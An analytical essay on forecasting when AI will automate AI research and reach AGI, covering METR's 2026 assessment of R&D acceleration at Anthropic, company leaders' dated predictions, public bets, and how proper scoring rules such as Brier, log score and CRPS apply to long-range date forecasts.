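A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress as a whole is much more impressive than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using a doubling as the example. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software, and AI researchers contribute mainly to software. Software would therefore have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important,

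research output ∝ √(labor × computing power)

With the same computing power, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labor. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research is faster, so Cotra estimates that AI must now be multiplying labor by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The match is encouraging, but Cotra says the true figure could easily be much higher or lower than ten.

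The largest doubt concerns evidence that outsiders can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which is what matters most to the forecast.

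The published figures also depend on how METR analyzed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3, which would have surprised few people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

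Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

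### A result the model had almost ruled out

Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts less than three months before METR's report. Even the most aggressive of the three versions, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

An outcome with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, so a single miss doesn't refute the model. But the forecast was for only three months ahead, when the model had the least time to go wrong, and the other authors' versions did even worse. If a rival model had given the same result a 40% chance, the odds favoring it over this one should now be at least ten times what they were before. The miss also concerned the feedback from AI to AI research, which determines most of what the model predicts after coding is automated. The authors had lowered their estimate of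 that feedback in late 2025, apparently by too much.

All of this assumes that 1.7 is correct. If the true figure is 1.3, the model may have been about right and the November revision mistaken.

The authors couldn't establish why the model had failed, but they needed a new forecast, so they compared several methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
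| Extend the growth in the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method discards at least 96% of the runs, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. In most of the remaining runs, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. If these runs reached a speed-up of 1.7 for the wrong reasons, their later dates will be wrong too. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moved the dates later. Most of the simpler methods use information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent estimates would be.

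On November 10, all the authors forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that the dates moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He points out that a small change in the rate of exponential growth can move a date a long way. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. The AI Futures Project could reply that an outside investigation is better evidence than a company's statements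 about itself. But it had cited similar statements in April and given them little weight, so part of the November revision may have been overdue.

SAR is also a long way from TED-AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain from extra AI labor. But the shortage could still hold back research later, when AI labor is far more plentiful.

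TED-AI must also master work that is hard to check, where the evidence is less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing good experiments is part of AI research, so these results raise some doubt about SAR in 2027 and more about TED-AI.

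The November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 45%. The authors want such a slowdown and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they get one, 2027 could end without SAR, and nobody would know whether their forecast had been right.

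## Dates named by company heads, researchers and critics

The AI Futures Project publishes definitions, probabilities and a model along with its dates, but the most widely quoted forecasts include none of these. The head of an AI company names a year in an interview or a post, the press repeats it, and readers have to guess what event the year refers to and how sure the speaker is.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, gave three dates in about two months of 2026. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports the first, from July. On August 31 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* takes this to include coding, research, writing, legal work and design. By late September he expected AI to be ahead of people in every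 field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026). These dates may not contradict each other, since he may have had different events in mind, but only the August wording is specific enough to check.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mostly avoids naming years. In July, ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The singularity usually means the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. The two statements appear to conflict, but nobody can show that either was wrong because the singularity has no agreed threshold.

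Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which roughly means a system at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be only one or two years away, or considerably further.

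| Person | What would arrive | Date named | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI "smarter than any one human" | end of 2025 | yes, missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI that does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | end of 2027 | yes, one clear exception would refute it |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | systems that "can figure out novel insights" | 2026 | yes, came true |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | the singularity | "on the eve" | no |
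| an OpenAI executive | an internal AGI system | end of 2026 | not by outsiders |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | powerful AI | perhaps 2027 or 2028, perhaps much later | no, any outcome fits |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | in five to ten years | only after agreeing on a definition |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and skeptic | human-level AI | about a decade away | only after agreeing on a definition |
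| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | yes, roughly |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | superintelligence, with a one-in-three chance | November 2027 | only together with many other forecasts |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online store | end of 2027 | yes |

The dates for Hassabis and LeCun come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions and lists both as pending. LeCun is known as a skeptic and Hassabis runs a leading lab, but their dates overlap.

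The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI. The prediction was already out of date by Forrester's criteria, under which AGI had arrived a month earlier. It could still be unfulfilled at the end of 2027 by the criteria of Metaculus's general question, which require a robot that can build a model car. The grade will depend on which definition the grader chooses after seeing what happened.

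### Forecasts that have come due

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked four as missed. Company heads made three of those four.

Musk made the clearest forecast. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his wording in full. AI already knew more facts than any human, but Musk hadn't limited his forecast to knowledge, and GPT-5 still couldn't store new experiences as people do. Marcus thinks that in August 2026 Musk simply moved the same prediction from 2025 to 2027. The new version leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but it requires AI to be superhuman at every digital task, which makes it harder.

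Amodei's forecast is much harder to grade. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Amodei replied in October 2025 that it was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Both verdicts are defensible because he hadn't said whose code he meant. Nobody measures AI's share of all code written worldwide, including by banks, governments and hobbyists, but it was surely far below 90% in September 2025.

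Even if everyone agreed that AI writes 90% of code, the figure might mean little. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI adds 900 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, the AI writes 90% of the code, but the programmer is as busy as before. Many people took the forecast to be about programmers' jobs, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

The third miss is Altman's January 2025 forecast that "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The words "may" and "first" make the forecast almost impossible to refute, though Cal Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* takes its failure for granted. By mid-2025, Altman was already writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year had brought agents capable of "real cognitive work". Only the part about companies' output could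 fail, and it did, unless changes at a few software firms are enough to count.

A grader can also score a forecast against a different event from the one predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger marked this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows the advice was bad, but Hinton's forecast was about how well machines would read scans, and a hospital can employ more radiologists even if machines read scans better.

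Skeptics have also made wrong forecasts. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", but AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem 14 months later. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering that question correctly. LeCun could reply that giving the right answer isn't the same as understanding the physics, but this defense relies on wording as much as Amodei's does.

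Lists of failed predictions make forecasters look worse than they are. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has only two categories, falsified and open, so it leaves out forecasts that came true. It also includes the 1970 magazine quotation that Minsky denied.

### Whether company heads were only a little too optimistic

Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and "only a little". Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

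The three misses seem to contradict this rule, but whether they do depends on how it extends to longer waits. Eighteen months instead of six could mean that events arrive up to a year later than leaders predict, or that they take up to three times as long.

| Forecast | Date named | If up to a year late | If up to three times the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 90% of code | Sep 2025 | Sep 2026 | Sep 2026 |
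| Altman, agents in the workforce | end of 2025 | end of 2026 | end of 2027 |
| Musk, smarter than any one human | end of 2025 | end of 2026 | mid-2029 |
| Anthropic, powerful AI | early 2027 | early 2028 | early 2031 |
| Musk, anything digital | end of 2027 | end of 2028 | Aug 2030 |

Only Amodei's period has run out under both readings, and his forecast came true at his own company but probably not in the world at large. Under the stricter reading, Musk's 2024 forecast has less than a month left and will fail unless GPT-6 Astra or a rival already counts as smarter than any one human. Under the looser reading, it has more than two years left. Todd's finding therefore still holds despite the misses, but partly because it allows such large errors. A factor of three is a much larger error in a forecast of AGI than in a forecast for next spring.

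Some of the leaders' forecasts also did well. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could produce new insights, and that year's results in mathematics proved him right. OpenAI had also made an AI research intern a company goal, and in September Altman announced that it had one (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). That success counts for less because the company both set the target and decided that it had met it. AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than what company heads usually say, so the three misses it records and Todd's milder verdict can both be fair.

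### What forecasters gain from an early date

In September an OpenAI executive said that the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. The headline of 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* links the claim to a contest for capital. AI companies need enormous sums for computing power, and investors pay more for a share in something that will arrive soon. If OpenAI says in January that it has such a system but can't release it, outsiders won't be able to check the claim.

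Anthropic's shares started trading on November 19, the day Zvi Mowshowitz published *AI #195* (2026) and two weeks after METR's report on the company. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) warns that a company about to go public benefits from evidence of acceleration, and notes that some of Anthropic's charts came from presentations to investors. METR is independent, but Anthropic decided which evidence readers could see.

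Early dates also attract attention. Musk's August post had 1.5 million views within days, more than a careful probability distribution would have had. Critics compete for attention too, so a newsletter writer known for doubting AI has as much reason to dismiss a forecast as a founder has to make one.

Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI labs amplifies any worry about AI, and recalls that the main dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. If he is right, a hundred worried employees provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observers would, because even sincere employees can influence one another.

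On the other hand, company heads see models months before release and decide how much computing power the next one will get. Their forecasts about their own products are partly plans, which they can help carry out. If their dates were pure salesmanship, they should have done much worse than disinterested forecasters, but Todd found the opposite. Inside knowledge helps most with forecasts for the next year or so, because those models already exist in some form, and much less with dates in the 2030s.

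In March 2025 the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2025) that Altman's and Amodei's forecasts might be "quite optimistic". But he said that people would plan for aliens if there were a chance of them arriving by 2030, and that they should take AGI at least as seriously.

### The changes of mind in November 2026

At the start of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, as saying that many people had moved their dates later over the past year because AI's performance was so uneven. By November, many had moved them earlier again, often in response to METR's report.

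In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Early in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He had argued for a year and a half that AI systems couldn't replace workers because they learned so poorly on the job.

Patel's main argument compares AI research with mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this, but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI lab mostly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can find out by experiment. Persistent trial and error, which AI is already good at, would therefore help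 more in a lab than in mathematics. The argument is weaker for large experiments, which depend on scarce computing power.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the chance of superintelligence within a year is "maybe" one in three if nobody slows down. He wants the labs to slow down, so his forecast isn't obviously meant to promote them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also moved his dates earlier, and writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview with Christiano pushed him further in that direction. These changes of mind aren't independent, because the people involved read the same report and then listened to each other.

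In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself explosively using a fixed supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He works at Google DeepMind, so inside knowledge doesn't always lead to early dates. He also made two checkable predictions for the end of 2027, that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

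### Bets with terms fixed in advance

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If a panel of judges decides that it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

Seven of the tasks are within reach of capable people:

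- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without made-up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins the bet only if AI completes eight tasks, so it must do at least one of these three.

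These odds show how sure one side was, unlike the even odds of the Kapor and Kurzweil bet. Brundage risks ten times as much as Marcus, so the bet makes financial sense for him only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding, whereas Marcus only has to think it has at least a 9% chance of failing.

The bet is still open. The proof task looks closest to completion, since Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, but the task covers "arbitrary" published proofs, a higher standard than one famous result. Marcus wrote in September that machines still make things up, which would count against them on the biography and legal brief tasks. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the judges may also have to decide whether solving a Millennium Prize problem is worthy of a Nobel.

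In an earlier bet, made in 2022, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think settled the bet in 2025 by reaching the gold standard with 35 points out of 42. AI Forecast Ledger records this as a hit for Yudkowsky, although he had said only that the result was at least twice as likely as Christiano thought, not that it would happen.

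Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that Musk's forecasts would fail, and says Musk never answered. Ingham calls Musk a trillionaire, which would make the bet about a millionth of his wealth. With so little at stake for Musk, we can infer almost nothing from the lack of a reply about how confident he is.

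## How a forecast of a date is scored

Yudkowsky won credit for the Mathematical Olympiad forecast, but calling a forecast a "hit" or "miss" doesn't show how much better it was than another. A scoring rule does this by turning a stated probability and an outcome into a number. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play", and such rules began in weather forecasting.

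### Three scoring rules

The Brier score is for questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AGI will arrive by a deadline:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The proof that this rule is proper is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. They expect to score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so their expected score is

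q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same whatever they report. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

A forecast of a date is a whole curve, so it needs a different rule. The logarithmic score uses only the height of the curve at the date when the event happened:

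log score = ln f(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density at date t, which is roughly the probability the forecaster gave to that year. Higher scores are better, though many statisticians reverse the sign. The forecaster with ten tickets, who gave 20% to 2029 and 10% to 2032, would score −1.61 if AGI arrived in 2029 and −2.30 if it arrived in 2032. If it arrived in 2031, a year without a ticket, the score would be minus infinity. Metaculus prevents this by adding a small, uniform amount of probability to every curve.

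The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole cumulative distribution F:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{t ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{t ≤ x} is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from then on. The expression in the integral is therefore the Brier score for "AGI by x", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all deadlines x. The result is in years, and lower is better. A forecaster who named a single date with certainty would score the number of years they were off by. If AGI arrived in 2030, the ten tickets would score about 3.5 years, slightly better than a forecast of 2034 made with certainty.

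Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for a near miss, but this can lead to odd results. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects that the CRPS favors outcomes near a forecast's median, however little probability the forecaster put there. Suppose someone expects AGI either soon or after a long delay, and spreads half of their probability evenly over 2027 through 2030 and the other half over 2043 through 2046. If AGI arrives at the start of 2029, in the middle of the early period, their CRPS is 4.2 years. If it arrives at the start of 2037, which they had ruled out, they get a better CRPS of 3.7 years, even though their log score is minus infinity, the worst possible.

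The CRPS also needs a cutoff date if a forecast gives any probability to "never". Without one, a forecaster who gave "never" 10% would have a penalty that grew without limit, by a hundredth of a year for every year after AGI arrived.

Both rules are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score under either by reporting what they believe. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Anyone who plans to compare AGI forecasts should therefore choose the rule before the result is known. Du recommends always including the log score, partly because differences in log score translate directly into odds.

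### Two forecasters and one deadline

At the end of 2026, two hypothetical forecasters estimate the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. A says 50% and B says 8%. A is close to Metaculus, whose median for the general question is in April 2030. B is close to LEAP, whose experts' answers imply a 20% chance by 2039. If that chance rose in a straight line from zero today, it would be about 6% by the end of 2030.

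| | AGI arrives by the end of 2030 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A's log score | ln 0.50 = −0.69 | ln 0.50 = −0.69 |
| B's log score | ln 0.08 = −2.53 | ln 0.92 = −0.08 |
| A's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B's Brier score | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| The evidence favors | A, by 6.25 to 1 | B, by 1.84 to 1 |

The odds in the last row are A's probability for what happened divided by B's. A gave AGI arriving a 50% chance and B gave it 8%, so if it arrives, the odds are 50 ÷ 8, or 6.25. The gap between their log scores, 1.83, is the natural logarithm of 6.25.

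A reader who trusted A and B equally at the start should put 86% of their trust in A if AGI arrives in time, and 65% in B if it doesn't. Arrival would shift trust more because B gives it a low probability, while A gives both outcomes a substantial one. Four more years without AGI would be only mild evidence for B.

One event is enough to rank A and B, but not to tell whether either is calibrated. A single event happens either 0% or 100% of the time, and both results are consistent with a forecast of 50%, or even 8%. Twenty events are still only a rough check, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance should expect anywhere from 6 to 14 of them to happen.

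Asking about more deadlines doesn't solve this. A forecaster could give a probability for AGI by the end of every year until 2076, but a single arrival date would settle all fifty forecasts. If AGI comes early, the probabilities for all the later deadlines will look too low together.

The ranking may also be due to luck. A third forecaster who said 99% would score −0.01 if AGI arrived, far ahead of A, even if nobody could have had good grounds for such confidence. If AGI didn't arrive, the same forecaster would score −4.61. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the better forecaster can still score worse on a single question.

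### What Metaculus offers for a question that closes in 2199

Metaculus derives its two main scores from the log score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats every outcome as equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability given to what happened,

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2

A perfect forecast scores 100. A would score 0 whatever happened, while B would score 88 if AGI didn't arrive by the deadline and −264 if it did. For a question about a date, the formula is

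baseline score = 100 × (ln f(t) − ln b) ÷ 2

where b is the density of a flat forecast. If the question covers a century, a flat forecast gives 1% to each year, and somebody who gave 10% to the right year scores about 115. Metaculus limits how sharp a curve can be, so the maximum is 183.

The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between that person's log score and each of the others'. With only A and B forecasting, A would get 183 and B −183 if AGI arrived in time, and A would get −61 and B 61 if it didn't. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so nobody gains just by choosing easy questions.

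Metaculus averages both scores over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero. Without this rule, forecasters could raise their scores by exaggerating the chance of an early resolution, though the rule seems unfair to people who were right.

In the FAQ's example, Alex has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest forecast that Alex will be fired by the end of the year is therefore 24% this week, falling to 5% if the review goes well. Alex could instead say 99% this week, because the question can only resolve early if the answer is yes. If Metaculus averaged the score only over the days before resolution, Alex would expect 68 points by exaggerating and 36 by being honest. When the days after resolution count as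 zero, the expected scores are 48 for exaggerating and 56 for being honest. The same applies to an AGI question, since only AGI's arrival can end it early.

This rule leaves almost no reward for forecasting the general question. According to Metaculus, the question closes on December 24, 2199, more than 179 years after it opened. If AGI arrives on April 15, 2030, the current median, the question will have been live for 5.4% of that time. A person who had held the best possible forecast since the first day would get about 10 points instead of 183. Someone who joined in December 2026 could get between 3 and 4 points. The same effort on a month-long question could earn far more points within weeks.

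Metaculus also calculates spot scores, which depend only on the forecast active at one chosen moment, regardless of how long it stood. For the general question, that moment was August 25, 2020, two days after the question opened. Anyone who joined later can't earn a spot score, and earlier forecasters can't improve theirs by updating.

If AGI hasn't arrived when the question closes, Metaculus will score forecasters on the probability they gave to later dates. According to Metaculus, the community's figure was 1.7% in February 2025. None of today's forecasters will be alive to see the result. They may have other motives, such as interest in the subject or their reputation, but the points give them very little reason to think hard about AGI.

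### Scoring while nothing has happened

We don't have to wait for AGI to begin scoring. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends and some of the patients are still alive. They know that those patients' dates of death lie after the end of the study, but not when. The log score for such a case is

score so far = ln(1 − F(c))

where c is the date of the check and 1 − F(c) is the surviving probability, meaning the share that the forecaster had placed after that date. Each year without AGI thus costs a forecast whatever probability it had put on that year.

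Someone who checks at the end of 2028 will see either an arrival date or "not yet". The forecast implies a probability for each result, so the ordinary log score applies. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains this reasoning, and *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this scoring rule is proper.

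Suppose A spreads the 50% evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, at 12.5 points a year, and B spreads the 8% the same way, at 2 points a year.

| No AGI by the end of | A's surviving probability | A's score | B's surviving probability | B's score | Odds favoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 87.5% | −0.13 | 98% | −0.02 | 1.12 to 1 |
| 2028 | 75% | −0.29 | 96% | −0.04 | 1.28 to 1 |
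| 2029 | 62.5% | −0.47 | 94% | −0.06 | 1.50 to 1 |
| 2030 | 50% | −0.69 | 92% | −0.08 | 1.84 to 1 |

A's losses grow each year because the same 12.5 points are a larger share of what is left. If 2027 passes without AGI, A has 87.5% left, so the chance of an arrival in 2028 becomes 12.5 ÷ 87.5, or 14.3%. It rises to 16.7% for 2029 and 20% for 2030. The surviving probability is the product of the yearly chances that nothing happens:

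0.875 × 0.857 × 0.833 × 0.8 = 0.5

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a method that forecasts dates using the same kind of product. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, a scorer can score each year as a separate forecast and add up the scores. This still works if A and B revise their forecasts every January.

A gave 2029 a 12.5% chance of being the year AGI arrives, and B gave it 2%. If AGI arrived that year, the odds would swing from 1.28 to 1 in B's favor to 6.25 to 1 in A's. Until AGI arrives, the forecaster with the latest dates always leads. Someone who ruled out AGI before 2050, or thought it impossible, would have a perfect running score of zero until then. A ranking of AGI forecasters in 2028 would therefore mostly reflect how late their dates were and show little about their skill.

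Scoring with the CRPS takes more care before the event has happened. Rindt and colleagues show that a popular version for unfinished studies isn't proper. If the event hasn't happened by the check, this version adds nothing for later dates, but if it has happened, the version penalizes probability placed on those dates. With a check on December 31, 2030, a forecaster could improve their expected score by moving all their later probability to that day. In one of their tests, where lower scores were better, a false curve scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9. Jonkers and colleagues repair the rule by ignoring everything after the check in both cases. Under the repaired rule, four years without AGI would add a third of a year to A's penalty and about three days to B's.

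All of this also assumes that the date of the check is unrelated to AGI. A skeptic who publishes the running scores just before a big release picks a time that favors their own forecast. A scoring site that shuts down because of the upheaval AGI causes would distort the scores more, since its last table would still show "not yet".

### When two forecasts are about different events

The 6-to-1 comparison works only if A and B forecast the same event. Metaculus's general question requires an AI to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test, while LEAP's question requires a majority of its panel to agree that AGI exists. If an AI met the Metaculus criteria in 2030 and the panel remained unconvinced, both forecasts would score well on their own questions. One person could consistently give 50% to the Metaculus event and 8% to LEAP's. The two numbers would then differ because the definitions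 do, and no outcome could show which was the better forecast of AI.

An unclear resolution distorts the comparison between forecasts as much as a difference in definitions does. If a committee has to decide whether a system in late 2030 qualifies, a yes favors A by 6.25 to 1 and a no favors B by 1.84 to 1. The ruling changes the comparison by a factor of 11.5, even if everyone agrees on what the system can do.

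Published forecasts often leave out the number that a scorer needs, so the scorer has to estimate it. A straight line through LEAP's figures would have given B 6% instead of 8%, and an arrival by 2030 would then favor A by 8.3 to 1. Conditional forecasts drop out of the comparison if their condition fails, as the AI Futures Project's dates would after a long slowdown.

Forecasters can prevent some of these disputes by fixing the grading rules early. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the *State of AI Report* graded its ten predictions from the previous year and found two right, five partly right and three wrong. It requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest. This is a good policy, but it can't be used to grade the report's "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check.

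### Predicting other people's forecasts

If the outcome is decades away, a scorer can use other forecasters' current views instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong track records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict their median is to work out the truth.

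Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Nobody gains by switching alone, so any of these numbers could become the accepted answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the serious modeling, and expect such modeling to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only answer that makes sense for them to give.

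In a randomized experiment on questions with known answers, people who predicted each other under this system were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes with a proper rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, a question that no later event could fully settle.

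A forecaster with unusual knowledge has a reason to ignore it, because the other group may not have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. A shared bias is harder to remove. For this, Karger and colleagues rely on choosing forecasters with good records, whom others will expect to be unbiased.

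That answer is weak for AGI because well-informed groups disagree about it. If A had to predict the median of a panel that resembled LEAP, A would say about 8% and keep the 50% private. If B had to predict the median of a group of Metaculus users, B would say about 50%. The organizer's choice of target group would largely determine the result. Also, two groups that expected AGI in 2050 would get nearly perfect scores even if it arrived in 2028.

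*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, nevertheless recommends the method for long-range scenarios, as a supplement to ordinary scoring. They acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and may extend only one to five years ahead. Used this way, the method would at least give people a reason to research AGI carefully, which Metaculus's points don't.

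### Checking forecasts against each other

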